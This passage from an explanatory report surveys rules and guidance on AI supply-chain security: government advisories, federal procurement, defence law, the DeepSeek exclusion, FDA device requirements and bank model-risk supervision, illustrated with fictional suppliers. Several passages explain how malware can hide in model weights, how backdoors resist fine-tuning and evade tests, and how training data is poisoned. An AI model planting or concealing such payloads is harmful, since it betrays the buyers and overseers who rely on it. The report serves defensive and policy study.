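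The agencies divide the supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. They give a "key question" for each risk, and they want the guidance to shape what buyers ask vendors. The questions are broad, so a supplier can answer with either reassurance or evidence. The table lists subjects from the guidance and answers that Larkfield might give.

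| Subject of the key question | An answer the buyer cannot check | An answer the buyer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Where training data comes from and how good it is | "We use high-quality data" | Letters from two insurers; the error rate in 500 labels that a second person rechecked |
| Tampering with training data | "We use trusted sources" | A hash for each dataset version and a log of who could edit it |
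| Harmful code in saved models | "We scan everything" | Weights in safetensors; the scanner's name, version and settings |
| Malicious changes to a model | "Our models are secure" | A signature over the whole bundle; the base model's hash |
| Weaknesses in libraries | "We update regularly" | An SBOM that includes indirect dependencies |
| Poor security at outside providers | "Our partners follow best practice" | A list of providers, with their latest audit reports and deadlines for reporting a break-in |

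Other questions concern leaks of training data, inputs designed to fool a model, and the risks that AI hardware adds. Another is how the buyer knows that a model contains no hidden malware. Changing the last digits of millions of weights barely affects a model's answers, so an attacker can store a program in those digits, even in a safetensors file. The program does nothing until other software extracts and runs it, so a buyer who refuses unknown scripts removes most of the danger.

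The agencies also suggest compressing or fine-tuning a model to break up hidden code, though this usually reduces performance somewhat. Because the publisher's hash and signature won't match the modified model, the buyer should check them first and record a new hash afterwards. Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning is a weak defence against backdoors.

The agencies tell organisations to require and maintain an AI bill of materials and an SBOM, or equivalent documents. They do not list the fields, but a buyer can use the expanded guidance with the G7 list, which came out two months later. India, which did not join the eight, has its own advisory text: its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, added AI bills of materials to its technical guidelines on SBOMs in July 2025.

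The advice on contracts is more concrete than the "key questions", which don't define an acceptable answer. A buyer could secure the right to audit the supplier, limit the use of the buyer's data for training, and set out who is responsible for each security task. A supplier that has agreed to an audit has to produce its logs.

The agencies recommend reproducible builds, in which users build the model themselves from its components and compare checksums. This advice is optimistic, because the method can work for quantised files, as in Liu and Tsai's tests, but rarely for a full training run. The agencies also write that attackers are already poisoning training data and that 2025 research found several victims, but they name none, so it is hard to judge from this how common the attack is.

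This guidance has no legal force, and the Australian agency says its material is general and should not be treated as legal advice. The guidance is useful mostly as a shared starting point, because buyers in Toronto and Seoul can ask the same questions and a supplier can prepare one set of answers.

### The federal attestation and its withdrawal

After Executive Order 14028, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-18 in September 2022, which told federal agencies to obtain a signed statement from a software producer before using its product. A companion memorandum, M-23-16, extended the deadlines and clarified the scope in June 2023. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the resulting form for these statements to the SolarWinds attack and smaller ones, and says it was meant to standardise how the government evaluated its suppliers.

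On the short form, a senior executive declared that the company built its software in secure environments, tried in good faith to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, kept provenance records for its own and other companies' components, and checked for vulnerabilities. A deliberately false statement could be a crime. The form did not cover models or training data, so Larkfield could have signed it truthfully without knowing anything about how Tarn Labs trained Tarn-7B.

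An executive who did not know of an intruder in the build system could have signed the form in good faith. The form could still expose a company that had no security process, because someone senior had to ask the engineers before signing it.

Russell Vought, the director of OMB, withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026 through a third, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from designing their own requirements, and ignored insecure hardware.

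| | Under the old memoranda | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement from the supplier | The agency had to obtain one | The agency may ask for one |
| SBOM | The agency could ask for one | The agency may write a right to a current SBOM into the contract |
| Rules for judging suppliers | A common form for the whole government | Each agency must write its own policy |
| Inventory of software and hardware | Required | Still required |

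Mayer Brown notes that agency heads remain responsible for the security of what runs on their networks. An agency can therefore still reject a supplier that offers no evidence, and the supplier cannot object that the government no longer asks for evidence.

For cloud platforms, Vought advises agencies that want an SBOM to request one for the "runtime production environment", meaning the software that is running. This is good advice for AI services too, because a provider can change a hosted model without shipping anything to the customer. An agency that wants to know about the model should name the weights in the contract clause, because CISA's 2026 SBOM elements let authors omit files that contain no code.

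Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach. The argument for the change is that a weather service and a tax authority face different risks, and that a form every supplier signs tends to become a formality. The main objection is cost, since a small company that sells to six agencies may now face six questionnaires without the staff a large company can afford to answer them. Vought calls the earlier process unproven, but his memorandum gives no evidence that separate policies work better.

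The withdrawal probably changed little for machine learning, because the old form never covered models. The duty to keep an inventory may matter more. An agency that buys ClaimSorter has to list it, but the memorandum does not specify whether the inventory should also include claims-router 12 and Tarn-7B. If those models are not listed, the agency could not tell whether the Tarn Labs break-in affected it unless Larkfield told it.

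### What NIST provides

NIST, the US standards institute, writes much of the technical material that agencies and companies refer to, but it does not regulate anyone. Two of its AI documents are final, and two projects are still in progress.

| Document | What it offers a supplier | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | A general method for identifying, measuring and managing AI risks, including those from other companies' data and software | Published January 2023; voluntary |
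| SP 800-218A | Secure development practices for generative AI, added to NIST's general framework for software | Published July 2024; voluntary |
| Cyber AI Profile | A guide to applying NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Control overlays for AI | Selections from NIST's catalogue of security controls, adapted to particular uses of AI | Discussion drafts |

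The Risk Management Framework is too general to serve as evidence. Larkfield could say it follows the framework and still have no record of its base model. SP 800-218A is closer to what buyers need, because its practices include checking training data for signs of poisoning before use, protecting weights from unauthorised changes and keeping provenance records. A buyer can ask to see the results of each practice.

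The draft Cyber AI Profile (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. The public could comment until 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed the project's status as reviewing comments. This is the same document under a new name, since SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for all AI. For now, a supplier can claim compliance only with a draft.

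The overlays may have more practical effect. Federal agencies already have to choose controls for their systems from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, which covers subjects such as access rights and logging. An overlay specifies which controls matter for one kind of system and how to apply them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) is a discussion draft for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast, such as ClaimSorter.

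NIST asked readers of the January draft whether it had chosen the right controls and level of detail. At the end of May 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), listed no overlay among its publications. NIST (2025) also sees value in linking the controls to the practices in SP 800-218A, but said this work depends on resources. With that link, suppliers could use the same records to satisfy both. Once an overlay is final, an agency could copy its controls into a contract.

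### Defence contracts

Congress has gone further for the military, with two sections on AI security in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025.

Section 1512 requires the Defense Department to write a security policy for the AI it uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The policy must deal with counterfeit parts, data poisoning, unauthorised access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) reports a 180-day deadline for the policy, which passed on 16 June 2026. A report to Congress was due by 31 August. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026), Congress wanted the report to cover, among other things, gaps in current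 practice and commercial tools that protect AI systems while they run.

Section 1513 directs the department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes that the department must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) explains that the department must then write the framework into its contract rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

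The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires defence contractors to show that they protect sensitive government information. Some may assess themselves, and others need an outside assessor. Extending CMMC to AI would produce a kind of audit evidence that federal civilian purchasing does not routinely require. An assessor could confirm, for example, that only four engineers could alter a model's weights and that somebody reviewed the logs, but not that the weights are free of backdoors.

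Section 1513 puts a duty on the department. A contractor has to comply only once the requirement appears in its own contract, which takes time. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* warns that some defence suppliers accepted earlier security terms without investing enough to understand or meet them, and adds that those who prepared early gained a competitive edge. Preparing early is sound advice here, even if law firms would be expected to give it, because nobody can recreate missing access logs years later.

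The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 was still under negotiation at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties were trying to add limits on advanced chip sales to China.

### Connected cars

American rules increasingly restrict components based on who made them, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. An early example is the Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, published in January 2025, which bars the sale of new passenger cars that contain certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian control, starting with model year 2027. The software ban covers automated driving systems, which rely heavily on machine learning. A similar ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030.

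In its 2024 draft, the department wanted companies to file an SBOM and a hardware bill of materials with their declarations of compliance. Companies objected that the lists would be expensive to compile and would expose confidential designs, and that their own suppliers might refuse to provide the information. The department dropped the filing requirement. Companies must still declare that they comply, check their supply chains and keep the supporting records for ten years, and the department can ask to see them. Companies can use an SBOM to support the declaration.

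The department gave up less than it might seem, because the SBOM elements in force at the time included a supplier's name but not its owner. A complete list could have named a subsidiary in Munich without revealing its parent company in Shenzhen, so a carmaker has to research ownership separately. But because the company keeps the evidence in its own files, the department will see it only if it has a reason to ask.

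### The order against DeepSeek

In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the same reasoning to a model developer, DeepSeek, under a 2018 law that lets the government exclude technology suppliers on security grounds. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July and was due for formal publication on 20 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. They must also remove other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

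Contractors have their own duties if their contracts include the standard clause on such orders. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) sets out what they must do:

1. Make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products, or products created with DeepSeek, to the government, or used them while carrying out the contract.
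2. Report anything they find within three business days.
3. Keep such products out of the contract from then on.

Suppose Larkfield sells ClaimSorter to a federal agency that handles injury claims from government workers. ClaimSorter's bill of materials names Tarn-7B as the base model and records that Tarn Labs has not published its training data. Tarn Labs might have built Tarn-7B by distillation, training it on answers from a DeepSeek model. Tarn-7B would then contain none of DeepSeek's weights but would have learned much of its behaviour from the DeepSeek model. That may or may not count as developed "using DeepSeek implementations", so a careful contractor would ask the agency.

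Larkfield might never discover the problem. Comparing weights, as Cisco's toolkit does, is least reliable for distilled models. Federal purchasing rules also define a reasonable inquiry as a search for information the company already has, with no audit required. A company with detailed lineage records may therefore find something it has to report, while a careless competitor finds nothing. The careless company still takes a risk, because the ban on supplying the product applies however poor its records are.

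The reasons DHS gave apply more to DeepSeek's app and online service than to its downloadable models. DHS cited servers in China, the collection of personal details when users open accounts, the possibility that prompts reach the Chinese authorities, and flaws in the iPhone app. An agency that runs the weights on its own server, with no internet connection, sends nothing to China. DHS also warned that the models may contain malware or other weaknesses. Safe file formats remove most of the malware risk but do not protect against a backdoor in the weights, and DHS can exclude a supplier without first finding a backdoor.

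ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies could request exceptions within 60 days of the order's issue by submitting an explanation and a plan to reduce the risk. Counted from 24 July, that window closed on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register, so a supplier that first learned of the order from the notice was too late to persuade its customer to apply.

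The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Director of National Intelligence issued separate orders. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the civilian order is broader because it covers products developed using DeepSeek, and the other two include no reasons. A supplier to both civilian and defense or intelligence agencies would find it simplest to follow the civilian order everywhere.

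### The House report on Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairmen want to extend these restrictions to all Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation on 20 November.

The chairmen cite the precedent of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about it in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing its origin.

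Chinese models are already common. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In August, 60% of the tokens in American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figures may understate the use of Chinese models because they exclude companies that run models on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually keen to shop around. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when customers access them over the internet.

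The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, whose Composer 2 model started from Moonshot's Kimi, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

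*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main proposals among the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, systematic tests of Chinese models, and an American programme to build open-weight alternatives. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. If Congress adopted the ban, every federal contractor would need reliable records of which base models its models were built from, because the ban could not work without them.

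Uren supports the American programme but finds the security argument "a bit handwavy". The committees say that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in Chinese models, and Uren replies that the same is probably true of any AI system. He also points out that the companies already take precautions. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks files against their hashes and accepts only secure formats.

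Uren is right about the technical point, because Goldwasser and colleagues' proof applies equally to a company in California and one in Hangzhou. But where tests cannot rule out a backdoor, a buyer has to rely on its trust in the developer, and a government may reasonably trust a company less if a rival state can give it orders. DoorDash's precautions would not fully answer that concern, because a backdoor planted by the original developer would pass the hash and format checks. Treating the model's actions as untrusted is the more useful measure, because it limits the damage no matter who planted the backdoor.

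The chairmen's strongest evidence of harm concerns criminals who use Chinese models, so it supports a different policy from restricting business use. They report that Zhipu, a Chinese company under American export restrictions, has released a model that can build complete cyberattacks, and that an attacker used a DeepSeek model in a series of break-ins at South Korean financial institutions. Barring a food-delivery company from sorting its inventory with a Chinese model would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model.

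The case for removing Chinese models is stronger in power stations and federal systems, where an undetected backdoor could do great harm and the cost of a more expensive model is small by comparison. For a company that sorts letters, good records and strict limits on what the model can do seem more proportionate than a ban.

None of the recommendations is law. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the two chairmen will lose control of their committees in January. The push for chip restrictions is bipartisan, which suggests some of the chairmen's ideas could survive the change in control.

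### Outside auditors for the largest developers

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The deadline carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the companies signed in September. The Accord is voluntary and does not bind the many smaller companies that adapt or resell models.

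Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must have hired their auditors, so the first auditors will start work before they know exactly what to check. Their reports could still help buyers of closed models, because an auditor at OpenAI could examine training records and access logs that customers will not see. For that to happen, the standards would have to cover the handling of data and weights, and customers would have to receive at least some of the findings.

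### What a supplier must do

Larkfield's duties depend on who is buying. The table assumes that each federal contract contains the standard clauses for its type.

| Customer | What Larkfield must do | What governments only advise |
|---|---|---|
| American insurer | Keep the promises in its contract | Follow the eight-country guidance and NIST's documents; supply an AI bill of materials |
| Federal civilian agency | Keep DeepSeek out, make the inquiry and report within three business days; meet any further terms the agency sets | Sign the old attestation form or supply an SBOM, if the contract does not require them |
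| Defense Department | Obey the department's own DeepSeek order; hold any CMMC certification the contract requires | Prepare for the AI framework before it reaches contracts |
| Carmaker, for automated driving software | Give the carmaker the ownership information it needs for its declaration, if the contract says so | Supply an SBOM |

A supplier can also create legal risk for itself by following advice carelessly. If Larkfield voluntarily sends an agency the old attestation form and attests that it keeps provenance records when it does not, it has made a false statement to the government. Larkfield would do better to send a bill of materials that marks Tarn-7B's training data as unknown.

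## Bank supervisors and medical-device regulators

The maker of an internet-connected medical device usually cannot avoid its regulator, whereas a software company that dislikes a federal agency's contract terms can sell to other customers. Device makers cannot sell most such devices in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed them, and since 2023 they have had to send the FDA a software bill of materials. Bank supervisors can go into a bank and read its records, including those on models it bought from others. In April 2026, American supervisors relaxed their guidance on what those records should contain and excluded generative AI from it. The EU now requires certain terms in contracts between banks and their technology suppliers.

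### What a device maker must send the FDA

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it has applied to new submissions for "cyber devices" since 29 March 2023. According to the text on FindLaw, a cyber device includes software that its maker validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. A program that looks for strokes in brain scans and alerts a doctor's phone meets all three conditions. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the FDA's definition "expansive". A USB port can be enough to meet it, even if nobody intends to put the device online.

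The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists what the maker must provide:

- a plan to monitor and deal with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, along with updates and patches
- an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components

According to the trade magazine 24x7, the duties apply to 510(k) submissions, the most common type, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They also apply to premarket approval, the full review for high-risk devices, and to De Novo requests, which are for new kinds of lower-risk device. A device on sale before March 2023 is exempt until its maker changes it enough to need a new submission.

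A submission without the required information may not reach a reviewer. Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers, says the FDA can put it on hold at technical screening, the first check for completeness. On the 510(k) route, the maker then has 180 days to send a corrected version before the FDA treats the submission as withdrawn. Reviewers usually raise less basic faults, such as a weak patching plan, later. The penalty is therefore mostly delay, which a company that has already built its device and hired a sales team has good reason to avoid.

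The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, makes non-binding recommendations that go beyond the law's minimum. It recommends a machine-readable SBOM that also shows whether each component is still supported and when that support ends. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that under the 2023 version, a maker unable to provide some SBOM information should justify the omission. Makers can do this for closed components, but the FDA does not have to accept the justification.

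### Devices that contain a trained model

Section 524B does not mention models or training data. If the maker of the stroke program fine-tuned a model from a public hub, it would have a weaker case for leaving the weights out of its SBOM than it would under the Cyber Resilience Act. The FDA has long defined off-the-shelf software as a generally available component whose full life cycle the device maker cannot control, and a downloaded base model fits that description well. The sensible course is to list the model with its hash.

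A separate FDA draft on AI-enabled device software, published in January 2025, gives more specific advice for trained models. It recommends that makers describe where their training and test data came from, how they cleaned and labelled it, and how they kept the two sets apart. It also lists threats that a submission should address, including data poisoning, model theft and altered inputs that trick the model. The maker of the stroke program might name the hospitals that supplied scans, show who could edit the labels, and report results from a hospital whose scans it never used in training.

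A device maker that expects to retrain its model can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the model and how the maker will test them. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA reviews the retraining method but not each new set of weights, so the maker's own records have to connect each new version of the model to the plan and the data used to train it.

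Hospitals also buy a lot of AI that is not a medical device, such as software that drafts notes or sorts bills, and the FDA does not review it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the US government on cybersecurity, included third-party AI risk and supply-chain transparency in its 2026 guidance programme. Its voluntary guide on the subject covers finding AI tools inside vendors' products, vetting them before purchase and tracking them afterwards. Federal privacy law requires a vendor that handles patient records for a hospital to sign an agreement protecting them, but that agreement need not disclose which model reads the records, so a hospital that wants this information has to ask for it in the contract.

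### How a bank checks a model

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, numbered SR 11-7 by the Federal Reserve. Model risk is the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or is used for the wrong purpose. The guidance asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent people validate them, and keep monitoring them in use.

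Suppose Penmarsh, a fictional American bank with $60 billion in assets, buys a model called LoanGuide from Larkfield. LoanGuide estimates the chance that a personal-loan applicant will default within a year. Larkfield trained this ordinary statistical model on loans from eight other lenders.

Penmarsh first adds LoanGuide to its inventory, with its owner, purpose, version, supplier and known limits. It then gives the model to validators who had no part in choosing it. They check whether the design suits these loans, then compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicts a 4% default rate for a group of 2,000 past borrowers, the validators expect 80 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 8.8, so 110 defaults would be 3.4 standard deviations too high, which chance alone would rarely produce. Defaults are not really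 independent, since one factory closure can make many borrowers default at once, so the validators would check loans from several years before concluding that LoanGuide is inaccurate.

For this test, Larkfield only has to supply a working copy of the model. The test shows whether LoanGuide is accurate on borrowers like Penmarsh's, but like any accuracy test, it cannot rule out a backdoor.

Once LoanGuide is in use, Penmarsh repeats the comparison as new results come in. *One inventory, one lifecycle* reports a Moody's survey in which 67% of investment banks, 58% of retail banks and 52% of commercial banks called their model governance mature, meaning they had a central inventory, risk tiers, independent validation and oversight. Moody's sells services in this field, and the banks were rating themselves.

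### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps most of SR 11-7's ideas but puts less pressure on banks to follow them.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
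| Review | At least once a year | How often depends on the model |
| Vendor models | Banks should require vendors to explain the design and supply test results | Banks should understand the design, data and performance, but may not receive the code, data or method |
| Main audience | Banks generally | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

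The new text also says that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote makes an exception: supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the change was meant to tailor the guidance to each bank's size and risks. It also withdrew several older documents, including the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

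Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked supervisors to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because those policies could hinder oversight of threats from AI. The agencies argue that detailed checklists take effort away from the risks that could cause a bank to fail. That argument is reasonable for a small bank with three simple models, but weaker for Penmarsh, where an examiner who finds no validation report for LoanGuide may now have to show that its absence is unsafe before demanding one.

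SR 26-2 is also limited as a source of supply-chain evidence. It covers inaccurate, badly designed or misused models but not sabotaged ones, so a bank could follow all of it without checking a hash.

### What the supervisor can ask and what the vendor can refuse

By law, federal examiners can look at any of Penmarsh's affairs, so the bank cannot withhold its records on LoanGuide. Under the Bank Service Company Act, they can also examine outside companies that perform certain services for banks, such as data processing. It is less clear whether the Act covers a vendor that only delivers a model file for the bank to run. In practice, the examiner asks the bank, and the bank has to get the answer from Larkfield.

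| The supervisor asks Penmarsh for | Larkfield may refuse to hand over | What Penmarsh could show instead |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory entry | Nothing, since the bank writes it | No substitute needed |
| How the model reaches its estimates | Source code and weights | A design summary, and tests that change one input at a time |
| The training data | Other lenders' loan records | Counts by year, region and type of loan, and results on Penmarsh's own borrowers |
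| Proof of independent validation | Its internal test results | A report by the bank's own validators or an outside firm |
| A history of changes | Details of each update | The hash and date of every version received |
| Who could have altered the model | Full access logs | An outside audit report, and a right to inspect after a break-in |

Larkfield has good reasons for some of these refusals. The other lenders never agreed to let Penmarsh see their customers' loans, and a competitor could copy LoanGuide from its weights. These reasons don't justify refusing to share hashes and dates, which reveal nothing about the method.

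An older law limits how much Larkfield can keep secret. American lenders must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the refusal. If LoanGuide produces only a score, with no way to find out which inputs lowered it, Penmarsh cannot give those reasons honestly and should not buy the model. The supervisor can enforce this law without any guidance on AI.

In September the banking agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on vendors in general. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that the proposal recognizes that a young technology company might not allow site visits or be free to share certain information, and lets the bank decide whether other factors make up for that. The proposal also drops the 2023 list of contract points to negotiate. The agencies extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according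 to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 guidance still stands. If the proposal goes through, Larkfield will find it easier to refuse such requests, but Penmarsh will still be responsible for what LoanGuide does.

### The EU's rules on technology suppliers

Penmarsh's subsidiary in Dublin is in a stronger position. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding law and has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies in the EU since 17 January 2025. The AI Act's high-risk rules will also cover LoanGuide there from December 2027, because they apply to models that judge the creditworthiness of individuals.

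DORA requires each financial company to keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and to give it to the supervisor on request. The standard form has fields for the supplier, the type of service, the function it supports, where the data is kept and, for important functions, the subcontractors behind the supplier. It has no field for a model's version or training data. A supervisor could use the register to find every bank that depends on Larkfield, but not to tell which of them received a tampered version of LoanGuide.

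Every contract must describe the service, where the supplier will provide it and how it will protect data. It must also oblige the supplier to help when something goes wrong and to cooperate with the bank's supervisors. If a service supports a critical or important function, as a model that decides who gets loans probably does, the contract needs stricter terms:

- measurable service levels
- notice of developments that could seriously affect the service
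- tested plans for continuing after a failure
- rights of access, inspection and audit for the bank, for anyone it appoints and for the supervisor
- a transition period so that the bank can move to another supplier

Larkfield cannot negotiate away these audit rights, because the subsidiary could not lawfully sign the contract without them. An auditor could therefore check who had access to LoanGuide's weights in June and compare the logs with Larkfield's account. The contract may allow another form of assurance if an inspection would affect Larkfield's other customers. DORA does not require Larkfield to search the model for backdoors, however, and the audit rights produce evidence only if someone uses them.

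DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the largest suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI laboratories.

### When the model sits behind an API

Suppose LoanGuide 3 adds a large language model run by an outside laboratory. Larkfield's software sends the model each applicant's bank statements through an API, a connection that lets one program use another over the internet. The model writes a summary and recommends a decision to a loan officer. Penmarsh has no contract with the laboratory, which American lawyers would call a fourth party.

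Only parts of the old method still work well in this arrangement. An inventory works as well as before. Judging whether the design is sound is harder, because neither Penmarsh nor Larkfield knows what the laboratory trained the model on, and nobody can explain a recommendation by pointing to a few inputs. Comparing predictions with results is still possible in principle, but it takes a year to find out whether a borrower repays a loan, and by then the laboratory may have replaced the model that made the recommendation.

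Monitoring matters more than before, and Penmarsh can do some of it alone. It could keep 500 old applications and run them through LoanGuide 3 every week. If an unannounced update changed the recommendation in 1% of cases, the bank would have a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one change (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Language models sometimes give different answers to the same question even without an update, so the bank would first have to measure that variation. The test would probably miss a rare fault. If a backdoor affected one application in 10,000, the 500 applications would have about a 5% chance of including an affected one.

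American supervisors have left this kind of model out of SR 26-2, but on 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for examiners reviewing generative and agentic systems. It sorts uses by how much harm a failure could do and how much the system decides alone, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can send payments may deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top of four tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. LoanGuide 3 would start in the second tier and move up if Penmarsh let it refuse applicants without a loan officer.

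This approach suits hosted models better than SR 11-7 did. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says a single validation may not be enough for a model that its supplier can change. The framework also lists data and model poisoning as threats, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. As for the laboratory behind Larkfield, Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) says the bank remains accountable even when a vendor has built the AI into its own product.

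The framework creates no duties, however, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The law firm recommends that contracts require the provider to keep the bank's inventory information up to date. For LoanGuide 3, Penmarsh should also ask Larkfield to keep the language model at a fixed version and give notice before changing it. Larkfield can promise a fixed version only if the laboratory offers one, and the laboratory will eventually retire it.

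State supervisors have their own framework for inspecting AI, published in September. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Each agency decides how much of the framework to use. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* gives an example of how it could work. If a bank says it uses no AI, an examiner may still ask for its lists of software, vendors and approved tools, and for records of recent system changes, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update.

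American regulators were also asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), an October Reuters report in Khaleej Times. Penmarsh could answer that question about LoanGuide 3 only if Larkfield named the laboratory and the laboratory disclosed any base model it had started from.

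### The United Kingdom and Singapore

British supervisors have mostly applied existing rules to AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its principles cover many of the same topics as SR 11-7, and Moody's notes that they extend to AI components built into a bank's processes. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, said it did not plan special rules for AI. Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this "wait and see" approach in January 2026 and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year.

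In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, and took comments until the end of January 2026. The proposal covers generative AI and agents as well as older models. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, and apply controls from development to retirement, including for AI from outside suppliers. The authority's guidelines are not law, but it can consider how well a firm follows them when judging the firm's risk management.

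The Singaporean approach seems better for LoanGuide 3 because its text clearly covers hosted language models, while a British bank has to work out how principles written for capital models apply to them. In both countries, the hard part is finding out what data the model was trained on, because neither supervisor's guidance obliges a laboratory with no contract with the bank to reveal it.

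## What enterprise buyers write into questionnaires, contracts and audits

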